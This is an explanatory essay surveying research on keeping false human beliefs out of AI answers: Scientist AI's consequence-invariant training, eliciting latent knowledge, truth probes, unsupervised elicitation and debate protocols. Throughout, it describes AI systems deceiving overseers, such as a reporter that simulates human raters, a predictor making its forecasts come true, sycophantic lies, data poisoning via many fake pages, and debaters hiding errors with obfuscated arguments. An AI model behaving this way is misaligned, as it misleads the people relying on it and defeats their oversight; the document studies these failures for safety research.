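In his talk, Bengio concluded from this argument that if a system sorts statements into true, false and unknown, its confident "true" and "false" answers can be trusted. At worst, he argued, it will answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. Nobody can deduce the answers to most questions about the future, so he proposed asking about the posterior instead. For example, instead of asking whether a patient will have a heart attack, one can ask whether the posterior probability of a heart attack lies between 0.90 and 0.95, which is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

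All of these accuracy claims are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. They do not establish how much of either a designer would need before a confident answer about a drug deserved trust.

### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

A predictor that can influence the world can be accurate without understanding anything, by making its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result, so he predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require *consequence-invariant* training. The training process may penalise the Predictor for departing from the posterior, but it may never reward or penalise a prediction because of what happens, or might happen, when people act on it.

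Under the same rule, engineers must use only the fixed dataset to choose between saved versions of the Predictor. If they later observe the effects of a prediction, they can add those observations to the dataset for a future system as ordinary records.

Consequence-invariance prevents human ratings from bringing beliefs into a model. Even if patients prefer to hear that the drug works, their approval never reaches the Predictor, so it does not learn sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Consequence-invariance also rules out the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton recommend.

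Such a passive system might be less useful, so Bengio and colleagues assign actions to a separate program, the *scaffold*, whose rules people can inspect. The scaffold can search databases or run simulations, but only to reduce the Predictor's error on the question at hand. Any new document must be contextualized before the Predictor uses it. The Predictor therefore does not control which evidence it receives, unlike the chess program that stops playing a move it wrongly undervalues. But if people decide which trials to run, their beliefs still affect what the dataset contains.

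The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses a symmetry, in which swapping futures that are equally likely given the past should not change how the training process behaves. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that the published prediction influences. Because upward and downward futures are mirror images, any pull the Predictor exerts towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side of zero. It therefore cannot bring the number to +5 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not stop the Predictor from bringing the number to zero, which is its own mirror image.

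From these ideas they derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that makes some specified harm much more likely even though the scaffold withholds answers it estimates to be risky:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of penalty. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The inequality follows easily once C exists, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Neither can be calculated in practice. To suggest why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that can harm 100 people only if the Predictor misjudges 100 messages to each. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem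 does not assume independence.

A false belief in the data could produce 10,000 errors at once, because they would all have the same cause. The theorem does not cover this case, since it measures danger using the posterior. If the dataset led the posterior to underestimate the harm from a heart drug, a Predictor that repeated the mistake for every patient would not count as dangerous under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data is good enough for the posterior to reflect a hazard.

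### Fields where the data contains only claims

Outside mathematics and formal science, most of the dataset would consist of communication acts, so a system might learn what "X is true" means from measurements in physics but be unable to apply it to history or politics. Bengio and colleagues answer that the rule about latent variables gives the system practice in every field, because it must estimate whether each assertion is true. They also expect a system that understands "is true" in one sentence to understand it in another, because language is built from reusable parts.

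However, practice in other fields does not ensure that the system will correct a popular mistake. Suppose that 80 per cent of the sources in some field assert X and nobody has measured whether it is true. Those sources may have recognised a truth or accepted a popular mistake. Both explanations fit the records equally well, so the system's answer depends on its prior and on how reliable sources were in other fields. If it carries over the rates of 0.8 and 0.6 from medicine, it will count each independent assertion in favour of X. But the assertions should count for nothing if authors in this field would assert X just as often when it was false.

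A system could also learn the wrong meaning for "X is true". In a field that contains only claims, "educated people believe X" explains who asserts X at least as well as X itself does. A system that learned this meaning would be a *human simulator*, answering with what a person would believe. Bengio and colleagues argue that the wrong meaning would raise the penalty because it would not fit paraphrases, contradictions, measurements and statements from other periods. Their argument is persuasive where people disagree or where measurements contradict them, but weakest for beliefs that nearly everyone shares and nobody has tested.

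When an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning as a possible problem. He said he had arguments against it happening but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing for it by checking whether the meanings of the system's latent statements match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This test would catch odd meanings, but an ordinary language model learned its meanings from the same human text.

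### Contested and moral statements

Another objection to contextualization is that a designer seems to have to decide whether moral statements can be true or false, which philosophers dispute, before recording "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues reply that the system would record only that a certain person said it, and everyone agrees that such a record is either true or false. They treat "Red is the best color" in the same way, as an expression of the speaker's preference.

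The reply works for the records but not for the latent variables. If someone asserts that torture is wrong, the system needs the variable "torture is wrong" only if that sentence has a truth value, so the designer still has to answer the philosophical question. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and that the system is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth even if there is one. They also leave it to people to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

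The distinction matters less for factual disputes, because "the drug prevents heart attacks" is true or false however much doctors argue about it. But many medical statements mix fact and preference. Whether a drug is "worth taking" depends on how a patient weighs its side effects, and the contextualization program would have to separate this from the claim about heart attacks.

### Knowledge that the system cannot put into words

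The Predictor is a neural network, and some of what it has learned may never appear in its answers. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this by requiring the system to reason through statements in ordinary language. The Predictor gives each statement a probability and uses those probabilities to reach its final answer. An explanation that sounds good but does not support the conclusion should therefore break the rules of probability and incur a penalty.

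They admit that this solution is only partial, because the network could contain information that has no equivalent in language or that the Explainer never reports. Bengio considers the remaining problem tolerable for safety, because a cautious user can refuse to act whenever the system's estimate is uncertain. This helps less when a patient wants to know whether a drug works, because the patient can't use an estimate that the system has formed but cannot report.

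### Deliberate deception

An audience member raised the concern that someone who knows how the system reads its data could try to deceive it. Bengio replied that a false web page would enter the dataset only as a record that a particular site carried the statement on a particular date. The system could then explain the page by supposing that its author was lying. Engineers would also have to make sure that each page came from the site named in the record.

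This helps against a single false page. But many false pages that appear to come from unrelated authors create the problem in the bottom row of the table, and a skilled attacker would hide the signs of copying. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design does not rule out attacks that affect the data as a whole or target the contextualization program itself.

### What remains to be built and tested

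The 2026 paper alone is not enough to build Scientist AI, because it describes what contextualized text must be like but gives no algorithm for producing it. Such an algorithm would have to identify speakers, separate claims from preferences and recognise genuine measurements across roughly all the text used to train current models. If engineers used an existing language model to do this, falsehoods it had learned could influence which sentences it labelled as fact. Defaulting to communication acts reduces this risk, since the program can record who said what when a sentence's status is unclear.

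Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one of the causal models the system can consider is correct, that the data will eventually reveal what can be known about the world's causal structure, and that the mechanisms behind past events will also govern future ones. They also assume that facts, and not just beliefs about facts, will play a central part in the explanations that come to dominate. They say that a working system would have to test the assumptions about language and explanation.

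They suggest some of the tests. An experimenter could ask a trained system whether a claim is true and whether people assert it, and check that the answers differ where they should. The experimenter could also paraphrase or translate a question and check that the answer stays the same. LawZero has published an experiment which found that language models can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity, but it does not bear on whether contextualization works.

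Bengio and colleagues do not want to start the Predictor from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned from text without the labels. But they suggest that researchers could continue training one on contextualized data with the new objective, then compare its accuracy and safety with those of ordinary models. This would take much less compute than training a Predictor from scratch. If false beliefs from the original training remained, though, the researchers would not know whether the design or the starting model was responsible.

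## The view that the truth is already in the model and must be read out without human labels

Scientist AI would require engineers to train a new system on relabelled text, but other researchers think that an ordinary model may already contain the truth. Suppose a chatbot has read the trial report and all the favourable articles about the drug, and tells patients that the drug works because its raters liked that answer. Its network may still represent the fact that the drug is useless, since this would help it predict what statisticians write. Researchers use the term *latent knowledge* for information that a model uses to make predictions but does not report. If someone could read it out, nobody would have to label medical claims as true or false.

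### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the problem using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's main part, a predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the video.

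Now suppose a thief will take the diamond and make the camera keep showing it. The predicted video shows the diamond in place. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it would have predicted an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues want the system to use that information when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

A *reporter* is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. The obvious approach is to train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, hoping that it also answers honestly in harder cases, but two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts into words where the diamond is according to the predictor's model of the world. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person who watched the video would reach. When people can tell what happened,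 the two answers are the same, so both reporters get the same score. The answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

Labelling errors make matters worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong, a human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a direct translator that is right every time matches only 990.

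Christiano and colleagues claim only that nobody has ruled out that training would otherwise produce a human simulator. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, even if it might work in practice.

One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that people could think of. The operator exploits one that the observer overlooks, so the observer concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer will disagree with the label. The strategy fails if the reporter instead imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would match every label the operator could provide, but would still miss an attack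 that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

Another strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only needs to locate concepts such as "diamond" in the predictor's model. But the model of human reasoning does not grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as a vast number of atoms, finding the diamond among them might take a more complicated program than imitating a person.

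### What correct feedback can achieve

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams have a node for each fact about the environment, each decision and the score. Arrows show what affects what and which information a decision can use. In one example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. Arrows run from sunshine to the measurements because it affects them. But no arrow can run from sunshine to the score, because the developers who give the score did not observe whether the sun was shining.

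An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world. It is *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model. If o is what the system observes, y is an honest answer to a question about Y when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′,

with all probabilities taken from the system's model. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments honest and truthful answers coincide for a system that has enough information to infer Y correctly and is capable enough to do so. An evaluator who always grades correctly then rewards honesty by rewarding the truth.

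An evaluator's labels do not determine how a system will answer questions that the evaluator could not grade. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes. A system trained on these labels may learn to predict either whether the code works or whether the engineer would approve it. The two rules agree on all the training examples but disagree about code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the evaluator's approval an *evaluation simulator*, a term that also covers evaluators that are not human. Predicting approval is a natural way to generalise, because the engineer's verdict determined the system's score throughout training.

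Two results about evaluation simulators have been proved. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every optimal system is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method does not favour one optimal system over another.

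The theorem about learnable mistakes applies most directly to false beliefs. A system can easily learn a false belief that most doctors share, but has difficulty predicting a doctor's accidental writing errors. If doctors in 1985 had labelled answers about drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, the system that predicted their opinions would have scored best.

The paper's title overstates the other theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show how likely dishonesty is. The theorem also does not rule out methods that inspect a system's internal workings and favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, whose designers hope that paraphrases and measurements will penalise a wrong meaning of "true". They assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they set aside the possibility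 that the system has no concept matching "diamond".

### Why a text predictor might represent truth

Inspecting a language model only helps if it contains an estimate of what is true. It is trained to predict text, so it is not obvious why it would contain one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. A writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that can tell the first statement is false will therefore be better at predicting the second.

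They tested this idea on a very small model and an artificial language. Each example names two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When the model has to predict the second attribute, it has already seen the first. If the first was correct, the model should confidently predict the correct second attribute, but if it was wrong, any attribute could follow. When there are very many possible attributes, a model that can tell these cases apart lowers its average penalty on the second attribute by

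H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This gain is 0.72 bits if 80 per cent of the examples are true, one bit (the maximum) at 50 per cent, and zero if every example is true. Representing truth therefore helps a model trained on a mix of true and false text, but not one trained on perfectly reliable text. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of their small models, a representation of truth appeared even with 99.9 per cent true examples, but not with 100 per cent.

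The small model detects a false statement by comparing it with what it has memorised. It retrieves the subject's usual attribute and subtracts it from its internal record of the attribute in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a vector, or list of numbers, with a smaller overall size. The next step rescales every vector to the same size, which magnifies what remains in the small ones and makes the next prediction more confident. In a run with 99 per cent true examples, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training data, but the representation of truth appeared only after about 7,500.

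A full-sized model, Llama-3-8B, behaved as this account predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete a sentence about the language someone speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Annotators had marked about 2.1 per cent of the events mentioned in a collection of news articles as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an event happened, so a truthful report that a union called off a strike can count as "false".

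In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. If nine in ten sentences about the drug state that it works, this mechanism would classify that claim as true and the trial report as false. A larger model might do better by learning that trial reports tend to be right about other drugs. The toy model cannot show whether this happens, because it leaves out logical connections between facts.

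### Searching for truth by its consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's estimate of truth without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote two versions of each yes–no question, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They ran both through a language model and recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers. They then subtracted the average of all the "yes" lists from each "yes" list, and the average of all the "no" lists from each "no" list, to remove the difference caused by the last word alone.

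They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns each list into a number p between 0 and 1. It is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. Training minimises the average of this penalty:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min[p(x⁺), p(x⁻)]²

If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The table shows why the penalty needs both terms.

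| p for "yes" | p for "no" | First term | Second term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe could reduce the first term to zero by answering 0.5 to everything, and the second by rejecting both versions of every question, so the method needs both terms. It then averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to reach a final answer. In the first row the average is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

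Swapping the two numbers does not change the penalty, so the method sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used labels only to choose the more accurate assignment for each test set, and they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

On ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained on labels reached 83.7. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to try to make the models give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy on that model was 82.1 per cent without the misleading questions and 83.8 with them. In this one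 case, the probe found information that the model's answers did not reflect. But several of the datasets tested whether a review was positive or what an article was about, and false beliefs about such things are not a serious problem.

### Other things that are equally consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any yes–no property of the questions, there is a probe that tracks it with a penalty of zero. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question that mentions France, and do the reverse for every other question. Its two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so its penalty is zero. A probe could track the property "most doctors would answer yes" in the same way, so the penalty cannot distinguish truth from popular belief. The proof shows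 that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

Researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

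In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews whose answers everybody copies. It gave her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and then asked for the model's own view. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. This failure matters most for keeping human beliefs out, because a method meant to find the truth found somebody's opinion instead.

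In a third experiment, the prompts gave examples of Alice identifying the topics of texts. She was always wrong about texts on companies, because she disliked capitalism, and right about all others. The prompts did not state her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. Two simpler label-free methods were still accurate on company texts.

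Farquhar and colleagues point out that the film-review probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself. The experiment therefore shows that the probes found something other than the truth, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla represents what Alice believes. With a model trained to follow instructions, they got a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her view several times.

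They expect the problem to persist in better methods. More consistency rules might exclude "Banana", but a coherent set of false beliefs would also satisfy them, and representing what different groups believe helps a model predict internet text. Stricter rules might exclude some opinions of real people, who often contradict themselves, but they would not exclude a well-organised medical theory that happens to be false. Christiano and colleagues had similarly warned that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent.

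### Probes trained on undisputed facts

Many researchers instead train probes on labelled statements that nobody disputes, such as those about which country a city is in, and hope the probes will also work on disputed ones. This is the reporter strategy with a much simpler reporter, so its success depends on how the probe generalises.

Probes that try to read truth from a model's internal state have a mixed record. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) lists earlier studies in which probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on, or gave a different result when a premise came before the statement. Another study it lists got better results by training on more than 40 varied datasets. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested whether models still separate true from false statements internally as the statements become less like the training data, and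 concluded that the separation depends on superficial resemblance to that data.

Probes do especially badly with sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B and scored them by how often they ranked a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well among five types of truth, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies. They also missed lies in a setting that inverted the usual expectations, and a probe trained on that setting scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth.

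A single probe trained on all the domains together scored high on each of them, so the model does have a representation that also covers sycophantic lies. But researchers need labelled examples of such lies to find it. Before chat training, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types of truth. Training a model to please users may therefore make its knowledge harder to read.

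A probe can also pass its tests and still measure the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes fitted only in contexts where the model complies with its instructions. Such probes cannot distinguish the truth from the answer that the instructions prescribe, and further tests in similar contexts do not reveal this problem, even when the truth is still recoverable from the model's activity. The paper recommends tests in which the truth and the prescribed answer differ. The refuted claim about estrogen and Alzheimer's disease would make a good test of this kind, because a probe that tracks what the literature asserts would classify it as true. But researchers can only build such tests from mistakes that someone has already discovered.

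Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to human labels because they record what people know, which may not be what the model has learned. For example, the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for rejecting it. A probe trained to classify the statement as false will then pick up some other signal.

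Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also reject the assumption that a model must treat a statement as either true or false. They tested 16 models on statements that included some about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes confidently classified many of these as true or false, and in some settings probes did worse than asking the model. The models' activity contained a separate signal for "neither", and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that uses it.

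Contrast-consistent search makes the same assumption. If a model has hardly any support for either answer, a probe that reported 0.1 for both would be penalized 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, so training pushes the probe to favor one answer. The three-way probe avoids this, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad still train it on human labels, so their own criticism partly applies to it.

Even a perfect probe can only read what the model has learned. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of synthetic documents about why people use AI chatbots. One set presented it as fact that most users want to help others, another that they want to exploit others, and the other two gave more neutral motives. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-32B on each set, then applied a truth probe fitted to the original model using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations. In each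 copy, the probe rated claims from that copy's training documents as more true than claims from the other three sets.

The four sets contradict each other about users' main motive, so at most one can be right. The probe still seems to report accurately what each copy learned, which is a good result by Friedl and colleagues' definition. But it is a problem for a patient who wants to know whether a drug works. If the model learned from thousands of mistaken articles that the drug prevents heart attacks, an accurate readout of what it learned will repeat the mistake.

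### Making a model's answers agree with each other

A newer group of methods trains the model on its own answers instead of using probes. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that predict each other well. In its large-scale version, the model first labels every item in a dataset, and the program resolves contradictions, such as two different answers accepted for the same sum. The program then divides the items into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the other groups and uses that copy to relabel the group, so a label survives if the rest of the dataset supports it. It then resolves any new contradictions, trains the model on the updated labels and repeats the process.

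According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and related methods have matched models finetuned on correct labels. Contrast-consistent search did much worse, falling 12.5 percentage points short of a probe trained with labels. But these comparisons use questions people already have the answers to, so they show that the methods can save the cost of labelling, not that they would find the truth where the answer key is wrong.

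The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a reason to doubt this view. It defines a set of answers as more coherent the shorter its description under the original language model, so the most coherent set is the one to which that model assigns the highest joint probability. The theory uses this model because a model trained on the largest available sample of text is the best practical approximation to the process that produced the data, which for most text was people writing down what they believed.

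Suppose a model accepts thirty claims that the drug works and one that the trial found equal numbers of heart attacks in both groups. If the program treats these as contradictory, it has to change some of the labels. It might reject the thirty claims because they conflict with what the model has learned about trials in general, or it might reject the trial result because thirty claims contradict it.

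*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the differences between imperfect evaluators. During training, the model receives information about the quality of the oversight, which ranges from poor to good. Users then ask the trained model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In the drug case, the model might learn which answers satisfy a patient, a family doctor and a statistician who has studied the trial, and then extrapolate to a judge who makes no mistakes. No training example comes from such a judge, so the model could score just as well in training if it treated the ideal evaluator as another statistician with the same false beliefs.

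## The view that human judges should stay but decide very little

Some researchers want to keep human judges but ask them only questions that people answer reliably. For example, a physician may be wrong about whether a drug prevents heart attacks but still be able to count the heart attacks in a hospital's records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge dependably. To do this, designers use a *verification protocol*, a set of fixed rules about who makes a claim, who challenges it, and what the judge sees and decides.

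### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

The mathematics comes from *interactive proofs*, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In these proofs, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions that the prover could not keep answering correctly if the statement were false.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that they have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell. If the colours are the same, the prover must guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This protocol is complete, because an honest prover can always establish a true claim, and very nearly sound, because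 a false claim is very unlikely to survive 20 rounds. The verifier can check the claim without seeing colours, and their prior opinion about the balls doesn't affect the result.

Interactive proofs can check enormous computations, but only if the task has an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems become false when a computation uses a black box, such as a person's opinion on whether a trial was careful. Chen, Kalai and Xi give the intuition in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check every answer, so the protocol saves no work.

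### Debate

A second prover can solve this problem if the two provers compete. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, but the systems do not have to take opposite sides.

Suppose 1,024 hospitals took part in the drug trial. One system, the claimant, states that patients on the drug had 5,120 heart attacks, but the true total is 5,160. Instead of adding up all the records, the judge follows a protocol:

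1. The claimant gives one total for the first 512 hospitals and another for the last 512. The judge checks that they add up to 5,120.
2. The other system, the challenger, names a half whose total is wrong.
3. The claimant splits that half into two groups of 256 hospitals and gives a total for each. The challenger again names a wrong one, and so on.

Each round halves the number of hospitals in dispute, so after ten rounds only one remains. The claimant has committed to a figure for that hospital, say three heart attacks. The judge opens the hospital's record, finds five, and rules for the challenger.

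A challenger that can add will always find something to challenge, however the claimant hides the missing 40 heart attacks, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong. If the claimant gives correct figures throughout, the challenger can only lead the judge to a correct record. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, and never has to decide whether the drug works. A million hospitals would need only 20 rounds.

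Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers. They also prove that, with perfect play, debate can answer any question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the question, even if the computation takes extremely long.

The proposal depends on what they call its central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this claim as something to test in each setting. The claim holds for the hospital totals because both systems can add and the judge can trust the record at the end. But if a hospital had falsified its record, the judge would rule for the wrong side.

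They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network given only six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest system and a dishonest one took turns choosing the pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. The honest system won on 88.9 per cent of the images when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and on 74.4 per cent when it could change that digit during the debate.

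Arguments about a drug are harder to separate than the parts of a sum. Irving and colleagues concede that following a single line of argument works perfectly when the considerations combine by an operation such as addition, but may not work when someone has to weigh them against each other. They suggest having one system summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary.

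They also worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems right. If the claimant opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the challenger may have no way to win. A physician who is sure the drug works may reject a sound criticism of the studies that support it. Narrowing the dispute helps only if it reaches a question the physician hasn't already made up their mind about.

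### How much work each side has to do

The 2018 theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest system might need an impossibly long computation to defend a true answer. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side wins with work that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large the problem is. For example, a person might rule on a few sentences of a contract, and would not have to rule on more if the contract were a thousand pages long.

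The method requires each debater to write out its reasoning in full, in a form that people could check given enough time. The opponent points to the step in dispute, so people do not check the whole argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how little the judge has to read. They model a computation as a network of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that gate, its output and its two inputs. For a network of s gates, this takes at most

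log₂ s + 3 bits.

A network of about a million gates needs 23 bits. The result assumes all-powerful debaters, and the judge must know how the gates connect.

In the 2023 theorems, the correct answer to a question put to the human judge is whatever the human would say. During training, the debaters predict that answer from what they have learned about people. Doubly-efficient debate therefore uses only a few human judgements to find the conclusion that people would reach if they checked every step. The guarantee would hold even if that conclusion rested on a shared false belief, such as the one about extra heartbeats.

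### When nobody can find the mistake

A full argument that people could check may be too long for an AI system to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters would then have to use a shorter argument, which only an AI can follow, to decide which parts to expand. The hospital protocol does this by splitting a claim into parts and examining one of them. But a dishonest claimant can split a false claim so that nobody knows which part is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report finding such *obfuscated arguments* when they tried debate with people.

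Suppose the claimant says that 8,633 is prime. If it is not, it has a factor between 2 and 92. The claimant says it has no factor from 2 to 46 and none from 47 to 92. The challenger tries some divisions, finds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, and disputes the claim about the second range.

Now suppose the number has several hundred digits and is the product of two large primes. Both systems can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. One of the claimant's ranges must contain a factor, but the challenger has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that has no factors, and the claimant wins with a false claim.

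In response, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the challenger express uncertainty. A *prover* splits the claim into parts, and the challenger, called the *estimator*, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches something a person can judge. In each round, the prover gains or loses depending on how far off the estimate was and whether the prover was right about the direction.

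If the prover splits the possible factors of the large number into ten ranges, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors. Suppose the prover picks one range and says that 90 per cent is too low. If it cannot locate the factor any better than the estimator, it will gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten. On average it gains nothing, because 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot improve on, so it does not need to find the mistake.

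Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this protocol. A dishonest prover does badly on average against an estimator that uses comparable computing power, even if the prover obfuscates. An honest prover can always win if it can answer every part of the argument and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

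A conclusion that follows from ten steps, all of which must hold, has a ρ of 10. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, one step is always wrong and the conclusion always fails. The claim that most studies favour a drug, when two-thirds of them do, has a ρ of only 4, because changing the majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. Stability also affects how much training is needed. With d levels of splitting, the systems need on the order of ρᵈ debates before training gets a useful signal. For three levels, this is about 64 debates for the majority claim and 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

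Because the protocol requires stability, it may reject a correct argument that has many necessary steps, as mathematical proofs often do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving such steps to a proof checker. The estimator's work also grows steeply with the number of parts at each level, so each split must produce only a few parts. The guarantees describe averages over many questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict on a particular drug. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

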